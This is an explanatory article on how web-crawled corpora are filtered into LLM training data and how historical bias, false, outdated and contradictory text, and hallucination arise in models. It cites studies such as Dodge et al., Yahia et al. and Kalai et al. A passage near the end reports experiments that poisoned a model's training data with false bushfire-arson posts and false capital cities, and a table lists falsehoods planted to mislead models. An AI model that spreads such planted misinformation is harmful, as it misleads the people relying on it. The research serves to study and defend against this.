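# Training-data limitations of large language models: historical bias, inaccuracy and contradiction in web text

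## How web text becomes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Most of the information a model can give about the world comes from its corpus, the collection of text on which its developers train it, and most of that text comes from the web. Web text reflects past inequality and contains falsehoods and contradictions, and a model can learn these defects. Whether they disappear as the corpus grows depends on how developers turn web pages into a finished model.

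### From a web page to a corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and offers its archive for free. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) announces a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, a third of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Even a crawl of this size is a selection, because the crawler favours addresses near the core of the web's link structure and obeys site owners who ask crawlers to stay away.

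The next steps are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and code for every stage. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Each document is an HTML file that mixes the author's text with menus, cookie notices and scripts, so software first has to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies ready-extracted text, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that it contained too much boilerplate and that models scored better when the researchers extracted the text themselves. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 2.5 points or more on its core set of benchmark tasks.

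The next step is filtering. The Olmo team removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. They also used a language classifier to remove pages that contained no English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Other teams have used cruder rules. For C4, the corpus introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), Google's researchers deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues later showed in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that the word list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

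Deduplication reduces the collection further, because the web is full of copies. Exact copies made up 67% of what the Olmo team had left. Removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, brought the count to 9.8 billion documents. A last pass cut long passages that recur across pages, leaving 9.7 billion documents, about one in 26 of those at the start. Deduplication only compares wording, so if a thousand people make the same claim in their own words, all thousand pages stay.

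The team also scored each remaining page for quality. They trained a small classifier to distinguish chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from ordinary web text, then ranked pages by how closely they resembled the conversations and explanations. They dropped low-ranking pages and, having already removed the web's own duplicates, deliberately repeated some of the best pages up to seven times in the training mix. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, so a fluent, well-punctuated article that is wrong can pass as easily as one that is right.

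Finally, the developers mix in other sources. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Olmo 3's main training mix. Academic PDFs add 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia, the most heavily checked general reference text on the web, and its sister project Wikibooks together supply only 0.04%. Other teams choose different proportions. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) gave a single collection of books 12% of the weight in the Pile, a corpus of 22 collections, and set Wikipedia to appear three times in each pass through the data. Another collection in the Pile consists of books published before 1919.

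A growing share of the training text is synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. After the main run, the Olmo team trained on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, including new mathematics problems and Reddit threads turned into multiple-choice questions. NVIDIA included 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in Nemotron-CC, a corpus of 6.3 trillion. Most synthetic text is based on existing pages, so it can repeat their errors in new wording.

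Open corpora have grown about a hundredfold since C4. *Dolma* (2024), in the table below, is an ancestor of the Olmo 3 mix.

| Corpus | Size | Contents | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion tokens | Filtered text from one Common Crawl snapshot, April 2019 | Dodge and colleagues |
| The Pile | 825 GiB, roughly 300 billion tokens | 22 collections: web text, books, papers, code, court opinions, subtitles | Gao and colleagues |
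| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Web text, papers, code, public-domain books, social media | *Dolma* |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion tokens | The best-scoring part of a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl | Li and colleagues |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | Filtered text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Penedo and colleagues |

Developers now train on still larger collections. *ÜberWeb*, a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, all from public sources. The corpus supplied part of the training data for a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

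The leading laboratories do not publish their corpora. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their curation methods as trade secrets. Li and colleagues point out that even Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose parameters anyone can download, came with at most a coarse description of their data. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an Atlantic investigation that named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies training on Common Crawl's archive. The laboratories' corpora probably contain the same kinds of text as the open ones, but outsiders cannot check the proportions or the filters. Almost everything researchers know about defects in training text therefore comes from the open corpora.

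### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads the corpus, usually once or a few times over, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Write *q* for the probability that it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is the average of −log *q* over all positions:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

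Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is close to zero if the model gave every token a probability near 1, and tokens with low probabilities raise it.

If each word of the text "Bats are blind" is one token, a model might give "Bats" a probability of 1/1024 as the opening word, then "are" 1/4 and "blind" 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the three terms are 10, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 5 bits per token. Because models split text into tokens differently, Gao and colleagues prefer to count bits per byte, which here is 15 bits over 14 characters, or about 1.07. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. If these adjustments raise the probability of "blind" from 1/8 to 1/2, its term falls from 3 bits to 1 and the loss falls to about 4.3 bits per token.

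The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true. Bats can see, but on this text a model that expects "blind" does better than one that expects "mammals". To predict trillions of tokens well, a model has to learn grammar, geography, arithmetic and much else that is true, which is why pretraining works, but it learns false regularities in the same way. A low loss is also little guide to which biases the model has learned. Developers can forecast the final loss of a training run with reasonable accuracy from the model's size and the planned amount of computation, but work on forecasting social bias in the same way has barely begun, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

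A freshly pretrained model continues text. If given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 in three steps. They first trained the model on example answers with the reasoning written out, then on pairs of better and worse answers so that it came to favour the better ones. Finally, they had it attempt tasks and reinforced the attempts that scored well. In mathematics and coding, a program can do the scoring. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days on a large cluster, and post-training took about nine. Developers also use post-training to suppress unwanted behaviour, a habit that Biderman and colleagues compare to a film crew's "fix it in post". Post-training starts with a model that has already learned from the corpus.

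### Three defects in the text

Some ordinary sentences show what can be wrong with a corpus, and any large crawl is likely to contain many like them.

Historical bias is bias that remains in data even when the data describe the world correctly, because that world is or was unequal. For example, the sentence "Every president of the United States has been a man" is accurate, but it reflects the history of a country that for most of its existence barred women from voting, let alone holding office. A model that learns this pattern may predict that a president in a story, or a future president, is a man. Historical bias also appears in carefully chosen text. Penedo and colleagues examined the subset of FineWeb that they had selected for educational value and found "man" associated with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy", much as one would expect from pages about history and health.

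"Bats are blind" is simply false. If a model repeats it because the corpus contains it, the output is an inherited error.

A corpus of web text can contain contradictions. Some pages say the Nile is the longest river in the world and others say the Amazon is, because their writers measure the rivers differently. Some contradictions are only apparent, since two pages that name different prime ministers may each have been right when they were written. Dodge and colleagues note that it is often impossible to establish when a web document was written, so they used the date when the Internet Archive first indexed each page, which was available for only about 65% of the addresses in C4.

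A defect in the training data does not prove a defect in the model's output, or vice versa. A corpus may repeat a myth many times while the model still answers correctly, because the corpus also contains many corrections or because post-training trained the model to answer cautiously. A model may also state a falsehood that appears nowhere in its corpus by combining parts of what it learned into something plausible. This is usually called hallucination, and deleting false pages would not necessarily prevent it. Blaming an output on the data therefore requires evidence of a connection between them.

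In one of the earlier attempts to trace a model's bias to its training text, Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which Google had trained on C4. Each question made the model choose between people of two ethnicities, for instance by asking which of two women was a bad driver when the text gave no clue. Of the 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among those the model most often linked with good qualities and "Arab" among those it most often linked with bad ones. The researchers then counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mention either group. They found that 73.2% of those words were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". The gap was narrower in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

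The match between corpus and model is suggestive, but it is only a correlation, drawn mainly from two groups. UnifiedQA's makers also trained it on question-answering datasets, which may have their own biases. A stronger test would change the corpus and check whether the model changes too. Penedo and colleagues did this to choose their filters, training models that differed only in their data and comparing their benchmark scores. This took more than 70 models and about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, even though each model had only 1.7 billion parameters. They did not measure bias or truthfulness, but the same design would work for either. Only the laboratories that built the leading commercial models could run the test on them, since nobody else has the corpus.

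## Historical bias and how a model learns it

The sentence about the American presidents is accurate, so a fact-checker would not remove it. Because accurate text can still contain historical bias, defining that bias requires a standard other than truth.

In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) define historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values or objectives that a model should encode. They stress that this bias exists even when the sampling is perfect. Their 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, instead defines historical bias by its consequences. Under this definition, the bias is present whenever a model does harm because of how the world is or used to be, however well the data measure that world. Both definitions require someone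 to judge which patterns a model should reproduce, and counting words can't settle that question.

### What historical bias is not

Representation bias is a shortage of data about some part of the population, which leaves a model worse at handling that part. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them was worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms in pictures from Pakistan or India. A text corpus with few pages in Telugu has the same problem. Proportional sampling does not always fix it, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will still have few examples in the sample.

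Data can also measure the wrong thing. If managers at one factory watch their workers more closely than managers elsewhere do, that factory will record more mistakes, even if its workers don't make more. Suresh and Guttag call this measurement bias. Web text has a similar problem, because people write about what they find notable. News sites report plane crashes but rarely report safe landings, so counting pages is a poor way to learn how often planes crash.

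Plain prejudice, such as a forum post saying that women cannot drive, reports no fact about the world, past or present. Deleting the post would not make the corpus less accurate about women or driving, though the corpus would represent what people write on forums slightly less accurately. In practice, prejudice and outdated facts are linked. A 1955 advertisement for a "girl" to answer the phones expresses a prejudice, and advertisements like it helped to make most receptionists women, which an article from the same year may correctly report.

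The distinctions matter because the remedies differ, so "the data are biased" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack detector misses too many cases in women. Adding records of more women improves it. They also imagine a colleague whose program predicts which job applicants are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants. The program scores women lower, so the colleague also adds more women to the data. This doesn't help, because the new ratings come from the same sort of raters.

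### A hard case: the unnamed nurse

Suppose nine in ten nurses in some country are women, and a corpus accurately reflects this, with "she" used for nine in ten of the nurses it mentions. A model has to continue a sentence about a nurse whose name and sex the text does not give. For simplicity, assume the next word must be "she" or "he".

Pretraining pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9 for "she", because that gives the lowest average loss, about 0.47 bits. A model that gave each pronoun a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 1 bit every time. The training objective therefore penalises equal probabilities whenever one pronoun is more common in the corpus. If the finished model always writes the more likely pronoun, it will be wrong for about one nurse in ten, including every male nurse.

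One could argue that this is not objectionable bias. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, point out that "bias" in machine learning generally means prior information, which any system needs to act intelligently. They call an association "veridical" if it reflects the actual distribution of men and women, and reserve "stereotyped" for biases that come from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. On this view, the model has learned something true about nursing. A student who asks what share of nurses are women needs the true figure, and a model that had learned "half" would give the wrong one. It is also not always right to ignore a person's sex. Suresh and Guttag say that predictions should perhaps ignore it in hiring, but that in medicine it can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms.

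One reason to call this bias is that every mistake falls on a man. If the mistakes were random, any nurse might occasionally get the wrong pronoun. The same mistake also recurs in each letter, story and reference that the model drafts. Correct guesses may do damage too, because readers who keep seeing female nurses and male surgeons can come to think that each job belongs to one sex. Suresh and Guttag accept that a system can cause this kind of harm even when it reflects the world accurately. Their example is image search. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and Google had recently changed its results for "CEO" to show a higher proportion of women than before. In their view, the people affected and others with a stake should judge whether the results should match the real figure, and may decide that they should not.

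Much of this disagreement depends on the task. For a question about the workforce, nine in ten is the right answer. Applying that statistic to one particular nurse is a mistake because it only gives a guess, and the model could instead write "they", repeat "the nurse" or ask. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan similarly argues that developers should not try to scrub biases out of language but should set out explicitly which of them are acceptable in use. That seems right for the nurse, but it requires someone to decide which biases are acceptable, and pretraining has no step for that decision.

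### Who writes the web

The nurse example assumed a corpus that reflects the workforce accurately. Whether real corpora do so depends partly on who writes them. No census exists of the people who write web pages, and the best figures are for Wikipedia. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, report that 87% of its editors are men, many of them in their mid-twenties or retired. More than half of the editors give English as their primary language, although only 5.2% of the world's people speak it as their mother tongue. Hindi, with over 550 million speakers, and Bengali, with over 270 million, are both heavily under-represented.

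Wikipedia's choice of subjects is also lopsided. Navigli and colleagues sorted its articles by topic and found that those on places, sport, music, film and politics outnumber those on literature, economics and history by about ten to one. The Italian edition has much the same skew as the English one. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to a count cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024). Part of that gap is historical bias, because past societies kept women out of the careers that earn people biographies. Another part may be representation bias, if editors pass over women who qualify, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

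These figures are at least three years old, and Wikipedia is only a tiny part of a modern corpus. Shops, news sites and forums supply far more text, and their writers may be quite different from Wikipedia's. Navigli and colleagues also say that little research has examined how the mix of writers in a corpus affects the models trained on it. The 87% figure is therefore too little evidence to conclude that language models write like men.

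The evidence on language is firmer because developers choose the language of the training data. Filters like Olmo 3's English-only rule and C4's word list add representation bias to any bias already in web text. Navigli and colleagues also say that a model trained on the entire web would still be biased.

### From word counts to associations

A model does not need to read anywhere that nurses are women. It is enough that "nurse" and "she" turn up together more often than chance would bring them together. The usual measure of this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

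PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of sentences that contain word a, p(b) the share that contain word b, and p(a, b) the share that contain both. If the two words occurred independently, p(a, b) would equal p(a) times p(b), so the ratio would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. The PMI is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative when they appear together less often.

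Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, of which 1,000 contain "nurse", 100,000 contain "she" and 400 contain both. "She" is in a tenth of all sentences, so chance alone would put it in 100 of the 1,000 "nurse" sentences. The actual count is four times that. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so here it is 2 bits. If "he" occurs in 200,000 sentences and shares 100 of them with "nurse", chance would give 200, so the ratio is one half and the PMI is −1 bit. The PMI of "nurse" with "she" is therefore 3 bits higher than with "he".

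Suppose a toy model is trained only to predict whether "she" appears in a sentence. If it ignores the other words, it gives "she" a probability of 0.1, and the loss when "she" does appear is 3.32 bits. If it takes account of the word "nurse", it can raise the probability to 0.4, which lowers the loss to 1.32 bits. The reduction of 2 bits equals the PMI of "nurse" and "she". A real model predicts one token at a time from everything before it, but using a strong association lowers its training loss in the same way, whether the association is between "nurse" and "she" or between "Paris" and "France".

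PMI is a crude measure. It counts "she is not a nurse" as a link between "she" and "nurse", and does the same for a sentence in which "she" is the patient. Because it corrects for how common each word is, it can also rank the pronouns differently from a raw count. If "teacher" appears in 1,000 of the sentences above, 150 times with "she" and 200 times with "he", the raw count is higher for "he". But the PMI is 0.58 bits for "she" and zero for "he", because "she" is more likely than usual in sentences containing "teacher", while "he" is only as likely as usual.

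The first large studies of bias learned from text used word embeddings, in which an algorithm gives every word a list of numbers so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. Caliskan and colleagues took embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl text and adapted a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words. They reproduced every human association they tested. Pleasant words were closer to flowers than to insects, but also closer to European-American names than to African-American names. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's link with female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of the American workforce in that job. Caliskan and colleagues note that raw co-occurrence counts had given much weaker results in pilot work; embeddings strengthen the signal by compressing those counts.

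Text seems to record what people think about jobs as well as who does them, so the correlation of 0.90 may reflect more than an unequal labour market. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) found that embeddings for each decade of the twentieth century from 1910 followed women's movement into new occupations. They then tried to predict each job's gender association in embeddings of recent news text, using both women's real share of the job and people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female it was. With both predictors included, only the ratings made a significant difference. The two predictors overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the raters were online workers who may not represent the public. Jiang traced job titles through 127 billion words of American English from 1900 to 2019 and found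 a cultural bias against women's work, which employment figures alone would not reveal.

### When a language model acquires bias

An embedding has one fixed entry per word, while a large language model uses the whole context, so results for one may not hold for the other. The most detailed study of how language models acquire bias, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. It focused on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia, an older open family trained on the Pile.

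The researchers used two sets of English test sentences: 1,677 pairs from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and 2,106 examples from StereoSet. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other changes a word or two to reverse it. For example, one sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and its partner says that young people can't. They computed the probability the model gave each sentence, adjusted for length. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence had the higher adjusted probability.

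OLMo 2 1B's CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps of pretraining (6.82% of the total), from 46.1% to 58.1%. The rest of pretraining, on roughly 3.7 trillion more tokens, added only 1.6 points. The table shows the results that Yahia and colleagues report for this model, excluding a miscellaneous category of 11 pairs.

| Type of bias | Pairs | Untrained | Step 130,000 | End of pretraining | After post-training |
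|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 508 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 59.4% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Nationality | 216 | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Social class or occupation | 190 | 47.4% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| Sexual orientation | 93 | 28.0% | 43.0% | 44.1% | 40.9% |
| Age | 91 | 34.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
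| Physical appearance | 72 | 43.1% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Disability | 65 | 52.3% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46.1% | 58.1% | 59.7% | 59.7% |

The untrained model, whose parameters are random, scored 20.7% on religious stereotypes, where a neutral test would give about 50%. It had not been trained on any text, so something in the form of the test sentences must cause the low score, perhaps the length of the words or the way the software splits them into tokens. A score of 50% is therefore an unreliable sign of neutrality, and the change during training is more informative. The religion score roughly doubled during training, to 43.2%, so a final score below 50% does not show that the model leans against stereotypes.

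Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early in training because stereotypes are frequent patterns of words, which a model picks up by the same process as grammar. They found that the CrowS-Pairs score rose along with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 over different stretches of training. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since any two quantities that climb quickly and then level off will correlate.

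The researchers also tested whether the models leaned more strongly towards a stereotype when the words expressing it were more closely associated in their training text. For example, one test pair describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people. The researchers calculated the PMI of "Italy" with "lazy" and subtracted its PMI with "diligent", counting words that appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own training text. They did the same for the other pairs. After allowing for word frequency and sentence length, they found no link at the start of training. From step 2,000 onwards, a larger PMI difference went with a stronger lean towards the stereotype in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B and on both tests. In OLMo 2, the link persisted through post-training. Dodge and colleagues had compared two ethnic groups, whereas this analysis covers thousands of sentences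 and a dozen or so types of bias. The result is still a correlation, like the links that researchers have found between captions and pictures in image generators.

### Changing the seed, the data and the post-training

Yahia and colleagues also compared models whose training differed in only one respect, using sets of models that other groups had published.

The first comparison shows that a model's bias score depends partly on its random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models, trained on the same corpus with different seeds, had final CrowS-Pairs scores ranging from 48.8% to 52.8%. Scores for physical appearance varied by over 19 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs. No seed was reliably better than the others, so developers cannot reduce bias by choosing a particular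 seed.

The seeds give a yardstick for a more interesting comparison of 25 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens from a different data recipe. This is the experiment that Penedo and colleagues ran for benchmark scores, now applied to bias. The recipes had mixed effects:

- Leaving Reddit out of Dolma brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions.
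- Blending Dolma with DCLM-Baseline gave no steady trend. On StereoSet the pure corpora scored 61.0% and 61.9%, and a blend with three parts DCLM-Baseline to one part Dolma scored 63.5%, higher than either.
- Keeping only the top 10% of pages by one quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

Most of these changes are no larger than the spread between seeds, but one, from filtering DCLM-Baseline, is larger. The CrowS-Pairs score was 59.2% with the full corpus, 55.4% with only the 10% of pages that a classifier rated most educational, and 52.0% with the top 3%, the lowest score of all 25 recipes. This looks like a real effect of the data, but on StereoSet the strictest filter lowered the score only from 61.9% to 60.0%, which is within the margin of error. A model trained on the educational part of FineWeb also scored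 an unremarkable 57.2% on CrowS-Pairs. The choice of web text evidently changes which stereotypes a model learns and how strongly. None of the 25 recipes brought the overall score down to 50% on either test.

Post-training changed little. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.7% both after pretraining and after post-training, with small changes in individual categories, such as a fall for race and a rise for nationality. Yahia and colleagues also added random noise to the models' internal representation of the subject word, such as "Italy", which weakened the lean towards the stereotype. They then restored the original values at one position and one layer at a time to see which brought the lean back. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, much the same locations restored it before and after post-training. Values from the pretrained model also restored the lean in its post-trained version, and vice versa. The strength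 of the lean changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2.

The researchers conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining and cannot leave it to post-training, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. A sentence-pair test measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, a comparison that an assistant's users never see. Post-training might teach a model to decline to guess about Italians while leaving "lazy" more probable than "diligent" after the word "Italy". The researchers also tried a multiple-choice test in which the correct answer is often that nobody can tell, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, which made their bias scores meaningless.

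The study is also limited by model size. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the model behind DatologyAI's corpus, and the experiments on seeds, recipes and internal values all used models with 1.5 billion or fewer. Larger models may well acquire stereotypes early too, since they also learn frequent patterns first. It is less safe to assume that the much heavier post-training of a commercial assistant has as little effect as post-training did in this study.

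### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A model reproduces a bias if its output is as lopsided as its corpus, and amplifies it if the output is more lopsided. If 90% of the nurses in a corpus are women, a model that writes "she" for 90% of nurses reproduces the bias, and one that writes "she" for 97% amplifies it.

A model can amplify a bias even when it has learned the right probabilities. If it gives "she" a probability of 90% and always picks the likelier word, it writes "she" 100% of the time. Developers often reduce this effect by having the software draw words at random, but with a setting called temperature that favours likely words. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 0.7, odds of 9 to 1 become about 23 to 1, and "she" comes up 96% of the time.

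According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), an early study of image-labelling models, published in 2017, found more gender bias in the models than in their training data. Thaler and colleagues compared women's share of 220 occupations in American labour statistics, the words around each job title in the text dataset Dolma, and the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma.

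The researchers drew up to 100,000 documents per occupation from the corpus and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. To test the model, the researchers wrote 23 gender-neutral openings, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and generated 50 continuations of each opening for each occupation at each of four settings. Including two post-trained versions of the model, this produced over three million texts. They kept the texts that contained words of only one gender and calculated the share that were female. They defined amplification as the average difference between that share and the share in the corpus.

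Women were less represented in Dolma than in the real workforce, and slightly less again in the pretrained model's output. The gap between the workforce and the corpus is representation bias, since the corpus does not accurately reflect who does the work. Even in cleaning and healthcare support, which women dominate, the corpus was close to an even split, so a model that reproduced it perfectly could still refer to too few nurses as "she". The further drop in the model's output is amplification. Temperature does not seem to explain this drop, because the pretrained model gave similar results at all four settings. The counting method may explain some of it, because Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarded texts that mentioned both genders. A slight difference between the two counts is therefore not strong evidence that the model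 amplified the bias.

The post-trained versions mentioned women more often, which narrowed the gap in representation, but they still assigned jobs along stereotyped lines. The researchers had to prompt these versions with questions instead of half-finished sentences, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the result fits with what Yahia and colleagues found inside their models.

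## False, outdated and rarely stated facts

A model can learn historical bias from accurate text, but a lot of web text is wrong. A model can also get a fact wrong even if every page about it is right. The table lists five causes of wrong answers.

| Cause | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconception | "Bats are blind" | Inherited error |
| Statement that was once true | "Argentina are the men's football world champions" | Inherited error |
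| Fiction or satire read as fact | A spoof news article that recommends eating rocks | Inherited error |
| Planted falsehood | A lie about a vaccine, published to mislead models | Inherited error |
| Fact stated too rarely | A birthday that appears only in one obituary | Hallucination |

In the obituary example, the corpus contains the correct date, but the model fails to learn it and fills in a plausible one. In the other examples, the corpus contains a false sentence and the model repeats it. Many researchers use "hallucination" for both. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), for instance, lists false and outdated training data among the causes of hallucination. Only a search of the corpus can show whether the model inherited a particular wrong birthday or made it up.

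*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can anticipate famous myths, like those that questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark invite, but not every false sentence in trillions of tokens of training data.

Unlike other false statements, outdated ones were correct when they were written. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina being the reigning World Cup champion. This was true from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a fact-checker in 2024 would have approved it. Pages from those four years remain on the web. A corpus collected before the final contains no correction, and one collected in the weeks after it would probably still contain far more pages naming Argentina as champion than Spain.

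In May 2024, one of Google's AI-written search summaries recommended eating at least one small rock a day, repeating a joke from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google's search engine had supplied the page, so the error did not come from training. But training corpora also mix satire and novels with news, usually without labels, and a model lowers its loss by predicting all of them well.

### Testing whether false text causes false answers

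In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) changed a model's training text to test whether false text causes false answers. They used Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers further trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs for each. They asked each trained model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, without mentioning the false claim. Models trained on the false posts asserted the arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. The three kinds of text filled the same positions in training, so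 the false posts almost certainly caused the difference.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the three runs on false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each. The posts also made up 1.76% of the training text, far more than any one story's share of a web corpus. Some answers mentioned the arrests but not the figure of 183, so a check for the wrong number would have missed the false story.

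A learned falsehood affects some of a model's answers more than others. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each capital they altered, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct questions, every model preferred the false capitals at least 95.8% of the time on average. The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after truthful training.

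### Why a model errs on a perfect corpus

Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-trained predictor of text would still make errors about arbitrary facts even if its training data contained no false, outdated or fictional pages. No rule connects an arbitrary fact to other facts, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The proof doesn't cover systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

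A corpus might contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, 800 about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly and 200 about people who appear only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person. The removed statement stands in for a new one from the same sources, so about 20% of further birthday statements should concern people missing from the corpus. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

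A pretrained model imitates its training text. If a fifth of the birthday statements in similar text are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, roughly a fifth of the model's birthday statements will also be about such people. The model has no information about these birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

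The argument holds only if the model is calibrated, that is, if its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because if a model systematically gave some group of statements too much probability, scaling that probability down would lower the loss.

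Kalai and Vempala considered models that generate text without a question. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to answers such as "I don't know", and published it in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of those examples that contain the data's only answer to their question. m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

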